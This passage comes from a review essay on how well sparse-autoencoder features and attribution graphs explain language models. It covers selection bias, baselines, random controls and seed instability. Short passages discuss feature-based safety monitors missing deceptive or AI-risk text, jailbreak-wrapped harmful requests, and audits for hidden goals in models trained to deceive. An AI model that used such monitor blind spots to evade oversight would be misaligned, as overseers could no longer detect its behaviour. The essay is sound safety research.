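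The text excerpts printed in the paper come from the 20 inputs that activated each feature most strongly, so they show the cases where a feature best fits its interpretation. Nearly all of the strongest activations matched the interpretation, but weaker ones matched less well. The transport feature, for example, responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts. The online version also links to random activations.

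The team then drew features at random and compared them with neurons.

| Random sample | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the smallest dictionary | Correlation with every neuron in earlier layers | For 82 percent, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 |
| 100 features and 100 neurons | How well Claude 3 Opus could describe each one and predict its activity on new text | Features scored significantly higher on average |
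| 50 features and 50 neurons | The researchers' own reading of the activating texts | Neurons seemed significantly less interpretable |

These comparisons are the paper's best answer to the charge of hand-picking, because nobody chose the features. The 82 percent figure shows that most features are not copies of single neurons, but it doesn't measure how many of them a person can understand. The other two results do concern interpretability, but only relative to neurons, which are a weak standard because they so often respond to several unrelated things. The team did not use its results to estimate what share of features make sense.

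Even a perfect score on a sample of 50 would leave a lot of room for bad features. If a share $q$ of a dictionary's features is uninterpretable, the chance that 50 random draws include none of them is

$$(1-q)^{50}$$

This is still 5 percent when $q$ is about 6 percent, which in a dictionary of a million features means some 60,000 bad ones.

Random samples also provide little evidence about the safety-relevant features, because the team found those by searching. Suppose that ten features in a million represent betrayal, and that one in 10,000 of the others has a label that wrongly mentions it. A search of the labels would return about 110 features, and about 100 of them would be wrong, even though the labels are almost always right on this point. Researchers can discard many of the wrong matches by testing each one, but they can't assume that a feature found this way is as reliable as one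 drawn at random.

The examples of multi-step reasoning are a weaker guide to how often the method works. Templeton and colleagues called their Kobe Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with some words other than "Albany", the method found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts it found no interesting intermediate steps, possibly because Sonnet carried them out in layers the dictionary did not cover. The team doesn't report how often these failures occurred.

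Scaling Monosemanticity counted failures when it searched for families of concepts such as London boroughs and chemical elements. It fixed the list of concepts in advance and recorded which ones had no feature. Readers therefore have a better measure of what the dictionary lacked than of how much of its content was interpretable.

### Choosing the texts as well as the features

Some selection remains even when features are drawn at random, because researchers usually look only at texts that activate a feature. Gao and colleagues found that many of their autoencoders' latents had quickly recognisable patterns, but warned that these patterns can create an "illusion" of interpretability. For instance, every text that activates the neuron for "don't stop" contains the word "stop", so a person who reads only those texts cannot tell that most uses of "stop" do not activate it. Gao and colleagues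 expected the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

The OpenAI team printed one good and one bad example of the simple text patterns it used to describe latents. For every 100 times its latent activated, the good pattern predicted 56 and made about two false predictions. The bad pattern predicted five and made nearly 80 false predictions. These examples show how much precision and recall can vary, but not how many latents are at each extreme. The team did put its GPT-4 dictionary online for others to browse.

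A feature can also miss some texts that fit its description, even when the description is accurate for the texts that do activate it. In informal notes from August 2024, Anthropic gave the example of a "flower" feature that activates on a description of one flower but not another. Templeton and colleagues hardly measured how often features miss texts in this way, because they found it difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way.

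Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to do this at scale in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They didn't give the language model a description of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score.

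Researchers drew 10,000 features at random from a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. To check that these failures were not due to the new texts themselves, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with real activating examples. They judged 79 percent of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the feature.

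About 6 percent of the interpretable features therefore had poor sensitivity, but only 2,061 of the 10,000 features were tested. The others activated too rarely to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, or did not activate reliably on shortened texts. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may favour simpler features. A feature for an unusual kind of danger would probably be excluded.

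Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew from about 65,000 features to a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops activating where a more specific one does. For example, a "math" feature may be inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. If the trend continues beyond a million features, the largest Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries would have lower average sensitivity than those Tian and colleagues measured.

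### A success rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues were more open about their failures. They called the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and said that even in these cases they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They reported success on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Readers need that estimate to judge how reliable the method is, since ten good case studies could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. It implies about three failures for every success. But the researchers chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying. The success rate for ordinary conversations could be quite different, and is probably lower, because long prompts are harder to trace.

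The success rate also affects how much reassurance a failed search can give. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%$$

Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence of safety.

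The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems. This figure is also hard to treat as a base rate, because the transcoder may have missed some plans. If Haiku plans in a share $p$ of poems and the transcoder has the necessary features in a share $d$ of those, the team will find planning in a share $p \times d$. An observed rate of one half would then mean that Haiku plans in half of the poems if $d$ is 100 percent, and in about 71 percent if $d$ is 70 percent. The team did not measure $d$, so its figure is best treated as a minimum for the poems it looked at.

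In a separate test on 25 random poems, the researchers injected a word, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. This measures how often Haiku uses a plan it is given, so it doesn't settle how often Haiku makes one itself. With only 25 poems, the margin of error is also about 18 percentage points either way.

A team can also make choices within a single case, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they reported the range of layers with the largest effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits does not hold up under defensible changes to the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate with a variance, and warns that a single unstable result can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. These criticisms apply mainly to claims about exactly which components belong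 to a circuit. They do not undermine an experiment that changes a model's answer in a specific, predicted way.

Lindsey and colleagues also believe they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, which is relevant to the criticism about toy tasks. They call this a subjective judgement, since they did not register their predictions in advance or compare them blind.

### Casper's ten predictions

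On May 5, 2024, about two weeks before the Sonnet paper came out, Stephen Casper wrote down probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. The Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the full list. Casper scored his predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024), a blog post written on the day the paper appeared. A prediction with probability $p$ earned $1-p$ points if it was fulfilled and lost $p$ points if it was not.

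| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2. Pick features that seem interpretable and steer the model with them | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| 3. Give a cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its features and beat standard methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
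| 5. Show that running a model through its dictionary removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the dictionary's training data contained | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8. Detect anomalies without having seen examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9. Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
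| 10. Make edits that nobody had picked by first looking at the features | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Total | | | −0.74 |

Casper counted the search for safety-relevant features as fulfilling the third prediction. It did not fulfil the sixth, because the paper did not show that features could remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

The total is less informative than it looks. If $o_i$ is 1 when the paper did item $i$ and 0 when it did not, each item's points are $o_i - p_i$, so the total is

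$$\sum_i (o_i - p_i) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper's probabilities implied 3.74 achievements on average, and the paper achieved three. If the items were independent, the total would typically vary by about one, so this shortfall is ordinary. The same probabilities gave a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen. The forecasts did well, since the paper achieved everything Casper thought likely and none of the other items.

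Which items on the list were completed matters more than how many. A team can do the first three with examples of its own choosing. Most of the others would require it to outperform another method or deal with a problem it hadn't chosen for being easy. In its paper, Anthropic did only the kind of work that Casper thought the field already knew how to do, but on a much larger model.

Traders on the Manifold market bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market's creator resolved it as "no" in June 2025, after inviting traders to argue otherwise. Eight is a demanding threshold, and the result does not show how far short of it researchers fell.

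### The streetlight charge and the replies

Casper described the paper's demonstrations as "streetlight" work, after the story of a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see. The Sonnet team started with features it had already found and showed what those features could do. Casper wanted the demonstrations to start instead with changes that someone else had chosen, such as a random sample of the edits in an earlier paper on model editing, and to test whether the dictionary could make them.

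*EIS XIII* also objects to broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." That sentence is true if some features are interpretable, but readers may take it to mean that most are. The body of the paper it criticizes is more careful and says the four opening examples are only meant to show that interpretable features exist.

Casper worried that this kind of presentation misleads people outside the field. He pointed to a policy memo in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK parliament that researchers had solved the "black box" problem. Readers replied that the firm was to blame for its false claim, since Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained unsolved. They have a point, but the episode still shows how easily people can turn an existence proof into a claim about models in general.

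Another reader thought the criticism too strong because finding out whether a method works on larger models is an important result in itself, and people could have argued beforehand for either outcome. The reader added that independent researchers can run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. Only Anthropic could train a dictionary on Sonnet, so this is a good defence of the project. It is a weaker defence of how the examples were chosen, because random samples and tasks fixed in advance would have tested scaling at least as well.

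The reader also valued eye-catching results because they create excitement. Someone else disagreed, arguing that overrating results is especially harmful in a field where researchers hope to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

A third exchange concerned whether steering already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the paper had not properly compared steering with other ways of changing a model's behaviour, but conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because of the high upfront cost of training a dictionary.

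One commenter worried about using features to detect malicious behaviour. The commenter found texts that were plainly about AI risk but only weakly activated a feature for it, and a monitor with a high threshold would miss them. The commenter admitted to cherry-picking the example, so it too shows only that the problem exists.

### Sampling and automation since 2024

A few months after the Sonnet paper, Anthropic developed two automated tests of how interpretable a dictionary's features are. For the first, described in the August 2024 notes, the team listed concepts such as photosynthesis and planned obsolescence, and Claude wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they involved the concept. The team then took features that were active on only one sentence of a pair and asked Claude to predict which one. For the second test, the team gave Claude random pairs of features and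 asked which of the two a new text would activate.

These tests leave much less room for hand-picking, but the team ran them on a "medium-sized non-frontier model" and used them to compare dictionary designs. Automated scores have weaknesses, since dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

Attribution graphs are harder to sample because people have had to read each one. A graph takes one to two hours to read, so reading graphs for 1,000 random prompts would take a researcher roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Birardi and Paulo (2025) automated part of this work in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, but they tested their method on only five prompts.

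*ADAG* (2026) presents a fully automated way to group and describe the parts of a graph. Its language model described what activates a group of components about as well as people did, and described the group's effects on the output much better. However, the language model's score was for the best of 20 descriptions. The test also used the capitals circuit, which the paper calls particularly well understood. Testing a new tool where the right answer is known makes sense, but it doesn't show how the tool would do on behaviour that nobody has explained.

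*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) set its tasks before looking at the results. Claude wrote user queries that each targeted one paragraph of a long set of instructions, such as an arithmetic question for the paragraph about showing each step. The researchers then measured whether that paragraph received a larger share of the attribution than it did on a neutral query. It did in every case, with all three kinds of autoencoder they tried. Some effects were small. For a request to write a sonnet, the poetry paragraph's share rose by only about half a percentage point, to around 4.4 percent. Reporting weak results like this one gives readers a better idea of the method's usual performance than a single dramatic example would.

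Steering experiments may also become easier to specify in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. Researchers could use these connections to list the features they expect to work before testing any, and then report how many did.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies behaviour closer to what matters to users. Three small open models each responded to 20 messages disclosing suicidal thoughts. The researchers selected 20 of the 60 responses that scored high on a measure they call inattention, balanced the selection across the models, and labelled their graphs automatically. Because they state this rule, readers know that the graphs describe a problematic third of the responses, not the models' usual behaviour. They also say the graphs are descriptive and do not establish causes.

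The researchers wanted to understand larger models, but those lacked open weights or compatible transcoders. They even had to analyse one small model's responses using a different model from the same family. A team at Anthropic could draw a random sample of prompts for a production model, run an automated reader on all of them and publish the success rate, but none of these studies did so.

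## Comparisons with simpler methods and random controls

A success rate means little without a baseline, a simpler method to compare it with. A feature that catches 90 percent of harmful requests is a good result if the best simpler method catches half, but a poor one if a linear probe catches 99 percent.

Researchers also use controls, applying the same method to something that cannot contain the structure they are looking for, such as a network with random weights. If the random network scores about as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence that the method has found anything the trained network learned.

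The teams that studied Sonnet and GPT-4 mostly compared their features with single neurons or single dimensions of the residual stream, which are easy to beat. Comparisons with stronger baselines came later, mostly from other researchers.

### Probes built from a few examples

Templeton and colleagues compared Sonnet's features with one rival method. For several features, they took the example prompts they had used to find the feature and subtracted the activations on prompts without the concept from the activations on prompts with it. This gives a direction that, like a feature, can be used for steering. The team could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and steering with them failed in most cases, even where steering with the feature had worked.

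The comparison was hard on the rival method because it used so few examples. Suppose that a concept adds the vector $v$ to the activations, and that everything else about a prompt adds unrelated variation with total variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ prompts of each kind, the difference between the two averages is

$$w = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-} = v + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

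With one prompt of each kind, $w$ includes every other difference between the two prompts, such as their length and wording. Using 72 prompts of each kind makes the squared length of this error 72 times smaller. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their result applied only when there were few examples, and that it was unclear whether this gave features an advantage in practice.

They also argued for dictionaries on two grounds that do not depend on this result. A dictionary is trained once and yields millions of directions, while a probe needs its own set of examples for each concept. A dictionary can also reveal features nobody thought to look for, such as the one for inner conflict in the experiment where Sonnet claimed to forget a word.

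### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published mostly negative results on autoencoders. Several of them had built Gemma Scope, so they had no obvious reason to want autoencoders to fail. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already be useful for something.

The researchers tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, even in unfamiliar disguises. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests, and some of the harmful ones were wrapped in jailbreaks, pieces of text meant to get around a model's safeguards. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless but harmful-looking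 prompts that were not in the training data.

The team expected features to do well here. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer accidental patterns to use.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single feature could not even fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

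This was partly because the dictionary had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, its score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

However, the linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, so features could at best have matched it. The autoencoder also contributed to the probe's success. While examining features that separated the harmful and harmless prompts, the researchers found one that responded to question marks and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences from the data because the linear probe would presumably have learned them otherwise.

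### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks, which makes the result less likely to depend on one unlucky task. The tasks included telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team used Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries from Gemma Scope, and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B with *Llama Scope*.

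With that many datasets, feature-based probes are bound to do best on some by chance. To account for this, the researchers first used a validation set to choose the best of five standard methods for each task. They then added feature-based probes to the options, chose again, and checked whether performance improved on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they ended up choosing feature-based probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

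The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. None of these changes gave features a meaningful advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, ordinary probes generally did better.

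One of those failures occurred because a feature for mentions of living rooms did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature identified "living room" in English text with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French.

These results conflict with Anthropic's October 2024 report that classifiers built on features slightly outperformed ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Anthropic used a single dataset, and suggest that its baseline was too weak. Anthropic took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and did the same with each raw dimension of the activations. This method suits features but works poorly for raw activations. On 60 of their own datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum this way raised the features' win rate from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The rate fell to 8.7 percent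 against a better baseline, which learned how much weight to give each token.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

The Sonnet paper's most memorable results came from steering, and prompting is the obvious alternative. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four places in the models, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and had GPT-4o mini write examples of each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

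For steering, a language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

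| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

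The difference between averages had failed on Sonnet with a handful of examples. With 72 of each kind, it beat features at both jobs. Wu and colleagues report that each example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent. Data for all 16,000 or so concepts in one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries would cost less than $140. That weakens the argument about one-time costs, although someone still has to name the concepts.

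The table also suggests that bad labels caused much of the poor detection scores. Choosing a feature using the examples instead of the labels raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so the artificial examples can't have been very hard to tell apart. Using the examples to choose features didn't improve steering.

Prompting improved from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while steering with features stayed at about 0.17 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better, so features may fall further behind prompting as models grow. Anthropic's evaluation of bias-related features in Sonnet had also found no clear advantage over prompting.

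Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled data to select and describe features, which brought the features close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. Going by the original scores, that would be a large improvement but still well short of prompting. Their method also relies on the kind of supervision that a dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

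### Random networks

A feature can perform worse than a probe and still be part of what the model learned. Random controls test whether it is. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on open models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

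A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. The trained and random versions of the 6.9B model got similar scores across the layers. Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

These features are possible because language has structure of its own. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature,

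$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In the random ones it stayed lower.

So the trained dictionaries did contain something the random ones lacked, but the usual score did not reflect it. The result from Heap and colleagues undermines treating a high average score as proof that autoencoders capture what a model has learned, though they do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture it. Steering experiments and circuit tracing rely on different evidence and are largely unaffected.

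The control's results also depended on model size. In 2023, Anthropic had run a similar check on its one-layer transformer, and the scores separated the trained network from the random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed in the larger ones. A measure that researchers had validated on a tiny network was much less informative on a bigger one, which is the concern behind the small-model critique.

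### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary instead. In their main comparison, on Gemma 2 2B, they held each feature's direction close to its random starting point throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
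|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are less damaging than they look, because the restricted dictionary could still learn a lot while staying "near random". A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that it has learned, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

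A stricter version froze the directions. It explained only 58 percent of the variance and did worse at editing facts, with scores of 0.57 to 0.62, so training evidently matters for those measures. But in one comparison of how well single features detect a concept, the frozen dictionary tied with the normal one at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A good match found by searching a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated the concept.

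They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all common ones, while TopK, the design OpenAI used on GPT-4, recovered 43 percent. The data were simpler than a real model's activations, because each feature appeared independently of the others. Still, the experiment shows that explaining a similar share of the variance, as Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries did with at least 65 percent, is weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

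### Different seeds, different features

If a model has a definite list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to make the overall match as close as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

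Dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia shared 42 percent of their features, while dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Larger dictionaries on the same model overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Older ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones. Even among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the others.

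Some of these unmatched features were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This limitation matters most to anyone who hopes to certify a model as safe by examining all its features.

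Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less pessimistic results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature recurred across runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75 percent. Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation.

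The unstable features were not just noise either. Different runs found different directions, but each run's directions together covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field with different axes, one using distances north and east and the other using distances along its diagonals. Runs may also differ in this way on quantities that a model represents along a curve, like Haiku's count of characters in a line.

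Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one. So better training can reduce the problem, at least in GPT-2 with 16,384 features. Doing this for a dictionary of Sonnet's size would require repeating a very expensive training run several times.

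### Feature absorption

Even a stable feature can fail to activate on some inputs it should cover, and absorption is one cause. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a feature for words that start with "L" can be inactive on "lion" because that word has its own feature.

Sparsity encourages this. On "lion" both features ought to be active, which costs $2\lambda$ if each active feature adds a penalty of $\lambda$. But training can fold the general direction into the specific one:

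$$d'_{\text{lion}} = d_{\text{lion}} + d_{\text{L}}$$

The lion feature can now rebuild the same activations by itself, with a penalty of $\lambda$. This improves the loss, but the "L" feature now has an exception that its label doesn't include.

A deception feature used for safety monitoring could respond to most kinds of deception but miss a kind that has its own feature.

Absorption may be fixable. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also rebuild the activations from smaller subsets of their features, so the general features have to work without the specific ones. But Matryoshka autoencoders still recovered under a tenth of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, as did two other designs.

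### Whether these were the right tests

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not really test autoencoders. Even a perfect dictionary, with nothing missing and every feature meaningful, might not produce a better classifier than a linear probe. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and Marks saw no strong reason to expect that. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own study.

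Neel Nanda, who co-authored the DeepMind results, replied that this experiment was only one reason for the team's change of mind. Other researchers had also failed to make autoencoders useful, and problems such as absorption kept appearing. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should not have been so hard. He would have accepted a result close to the probe's, but took the large gap as a sign that the dictionary lacked the right concept.

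Probes also need labelled examples, and Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability is in cases where nobody can get them. A model that answers questions correctly might be reporting what it believes, or what it expects the user to believe. If the user is always right, both give the same answers, so examples labelled by the user can't separate them. A researcher who could see which features the model relied on might be able to tell which it was doing.

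Marks and others had tried something like this with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They found the features connected with gender and removed them, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the approach could work where there are no obvious words to delete. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

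### Finding what nobody was looking for

The strongest reply is that autoencoders are tools for discovery, but the evidence on this is thin. Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find two faults in well-known kinds of data. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature often did not match the labels, and inspection showed that the labels were often wrong. A panel of three language models rejected 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. In a set that mixed human writing with ChatGPT's, a feature that mostly responded to full stops separated the two fairly well, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

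The researchers then found that an ordinary linear classifier could expose both faults. It flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences, and it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Marks also mentions that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using features in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden goal.

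These comparisons favour the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues first found the faults with features, so they knew what to look for when they checked whether a simpler method could have found them. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed their own question-mark problem with linear probes alone, except by reading through the data. A fairer test would give the same faulty dataset to separate groups with different tools and compare whether, and how quickly, each group finds the fault.

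### How far the evidence reaches

Apart from the comparison on Sonnet, all these experiments used open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and some used GPT-2 or small versions of Pythia. The largest dictionaries had about a million features, while Anthropic's largest had about 12 million live ones. If results from small models may not carry over to large ones, then criticism based on these experiments may not either.

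Some of the faults may well be smaller in the labs' dictionaries. The living-room feature didn't respond to French, but Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in every language the team reported trying. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic picked its example for being striking.

Other results point the opposite way. Dictionaries trained with different seeds agreed less when they were larger, random networks became harder to tell from trained ones as models grew, and prompting improved faster than steering. If these tendencies continue, features would do worse on these tests in a production model. Each tendency was found in only a few models, so the evidence doesn't support extrapolating very far in either direction.

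### What people concluded

Google DeepMind's team had lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders before Gemma Scope 2 because of the harmful-request test and similar failures elsewhere. Smith and colleagues no longer expected autoencoders to transform the field, and suspected that it had invested too much in them. They still thought autoencoders worth keeping for exploring strange behaviour in models. The success of the linear probe convinced them that developers could already use probes to monitor frontier models with little computation. They planned to work on other things, including how further training changes a model internally and what happens inside models that researchers have trained to deceive.

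The team contrasted a "pragmatic" approach, which accepts imperfect tools if they help with a task, with the ambition of finding a model's true concepts. In December 2025 it adopted the pragmatic approach as its general policy and called it pragmatic interpretability. Under this policy, researchers should start from a safety problem, try simple methods first, and judge progress by measurable results on a task. Räuker and colleagues had asked for something close to this in 2022.

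Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of mechanistic research had produced little of practical value because it assumed that models could be reduced to a few parts a person can follow. In their view, complex systems often can't be reduced this way, and an explanation short enough to understand may leave out what matters. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict storms by tracking molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts like honesty.

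The success of linear probes fits their view, since a probe finds a useful direction without explaining where it comes from. But top-down methods also vary in quality. AxBench included linear artificial tomography, a top-down technique that Hendrycks helped to develop. It scored 0.712 on detection, about the same as features chosen by label, and 0.127 on steering, slightly worse than those features. Their argument about compression is also stronger against attempts to explain a whole model than against attempts to explain one behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, did not have to compress all of Haiku to show that it reached "Austin" through an intermediate step, "Texas".

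Those who want to continue working on autoencoders have also mostly given up the larger claim that they find the model's true concepts. One participant in the discussion with Marks described them as a neat way of making partial sense of activations, more like a method for clustering data. Marks agreed, and had never thought that a complete and exact account would be worth much more than a rough one. On that view, if interpretability can ever be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. DeepMind's team had started from nearly the same premise, and the two sides still disagreed about which tasks to try.

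## Use in audits and in assessments before release

In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing beforehand what they will find. Marks expected interpretability to be most valuable in cases like this, where nobody has labelled examples. Audits are also relevant to the charge of hand-picking, because someone sets the question before the auditors apply a tool.

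Researchers who plant a bad behaviour in a model know what an audit should find, but the model they are testing is artificial. When a company assesses a real model before release, nobody knows what the assessment missed.

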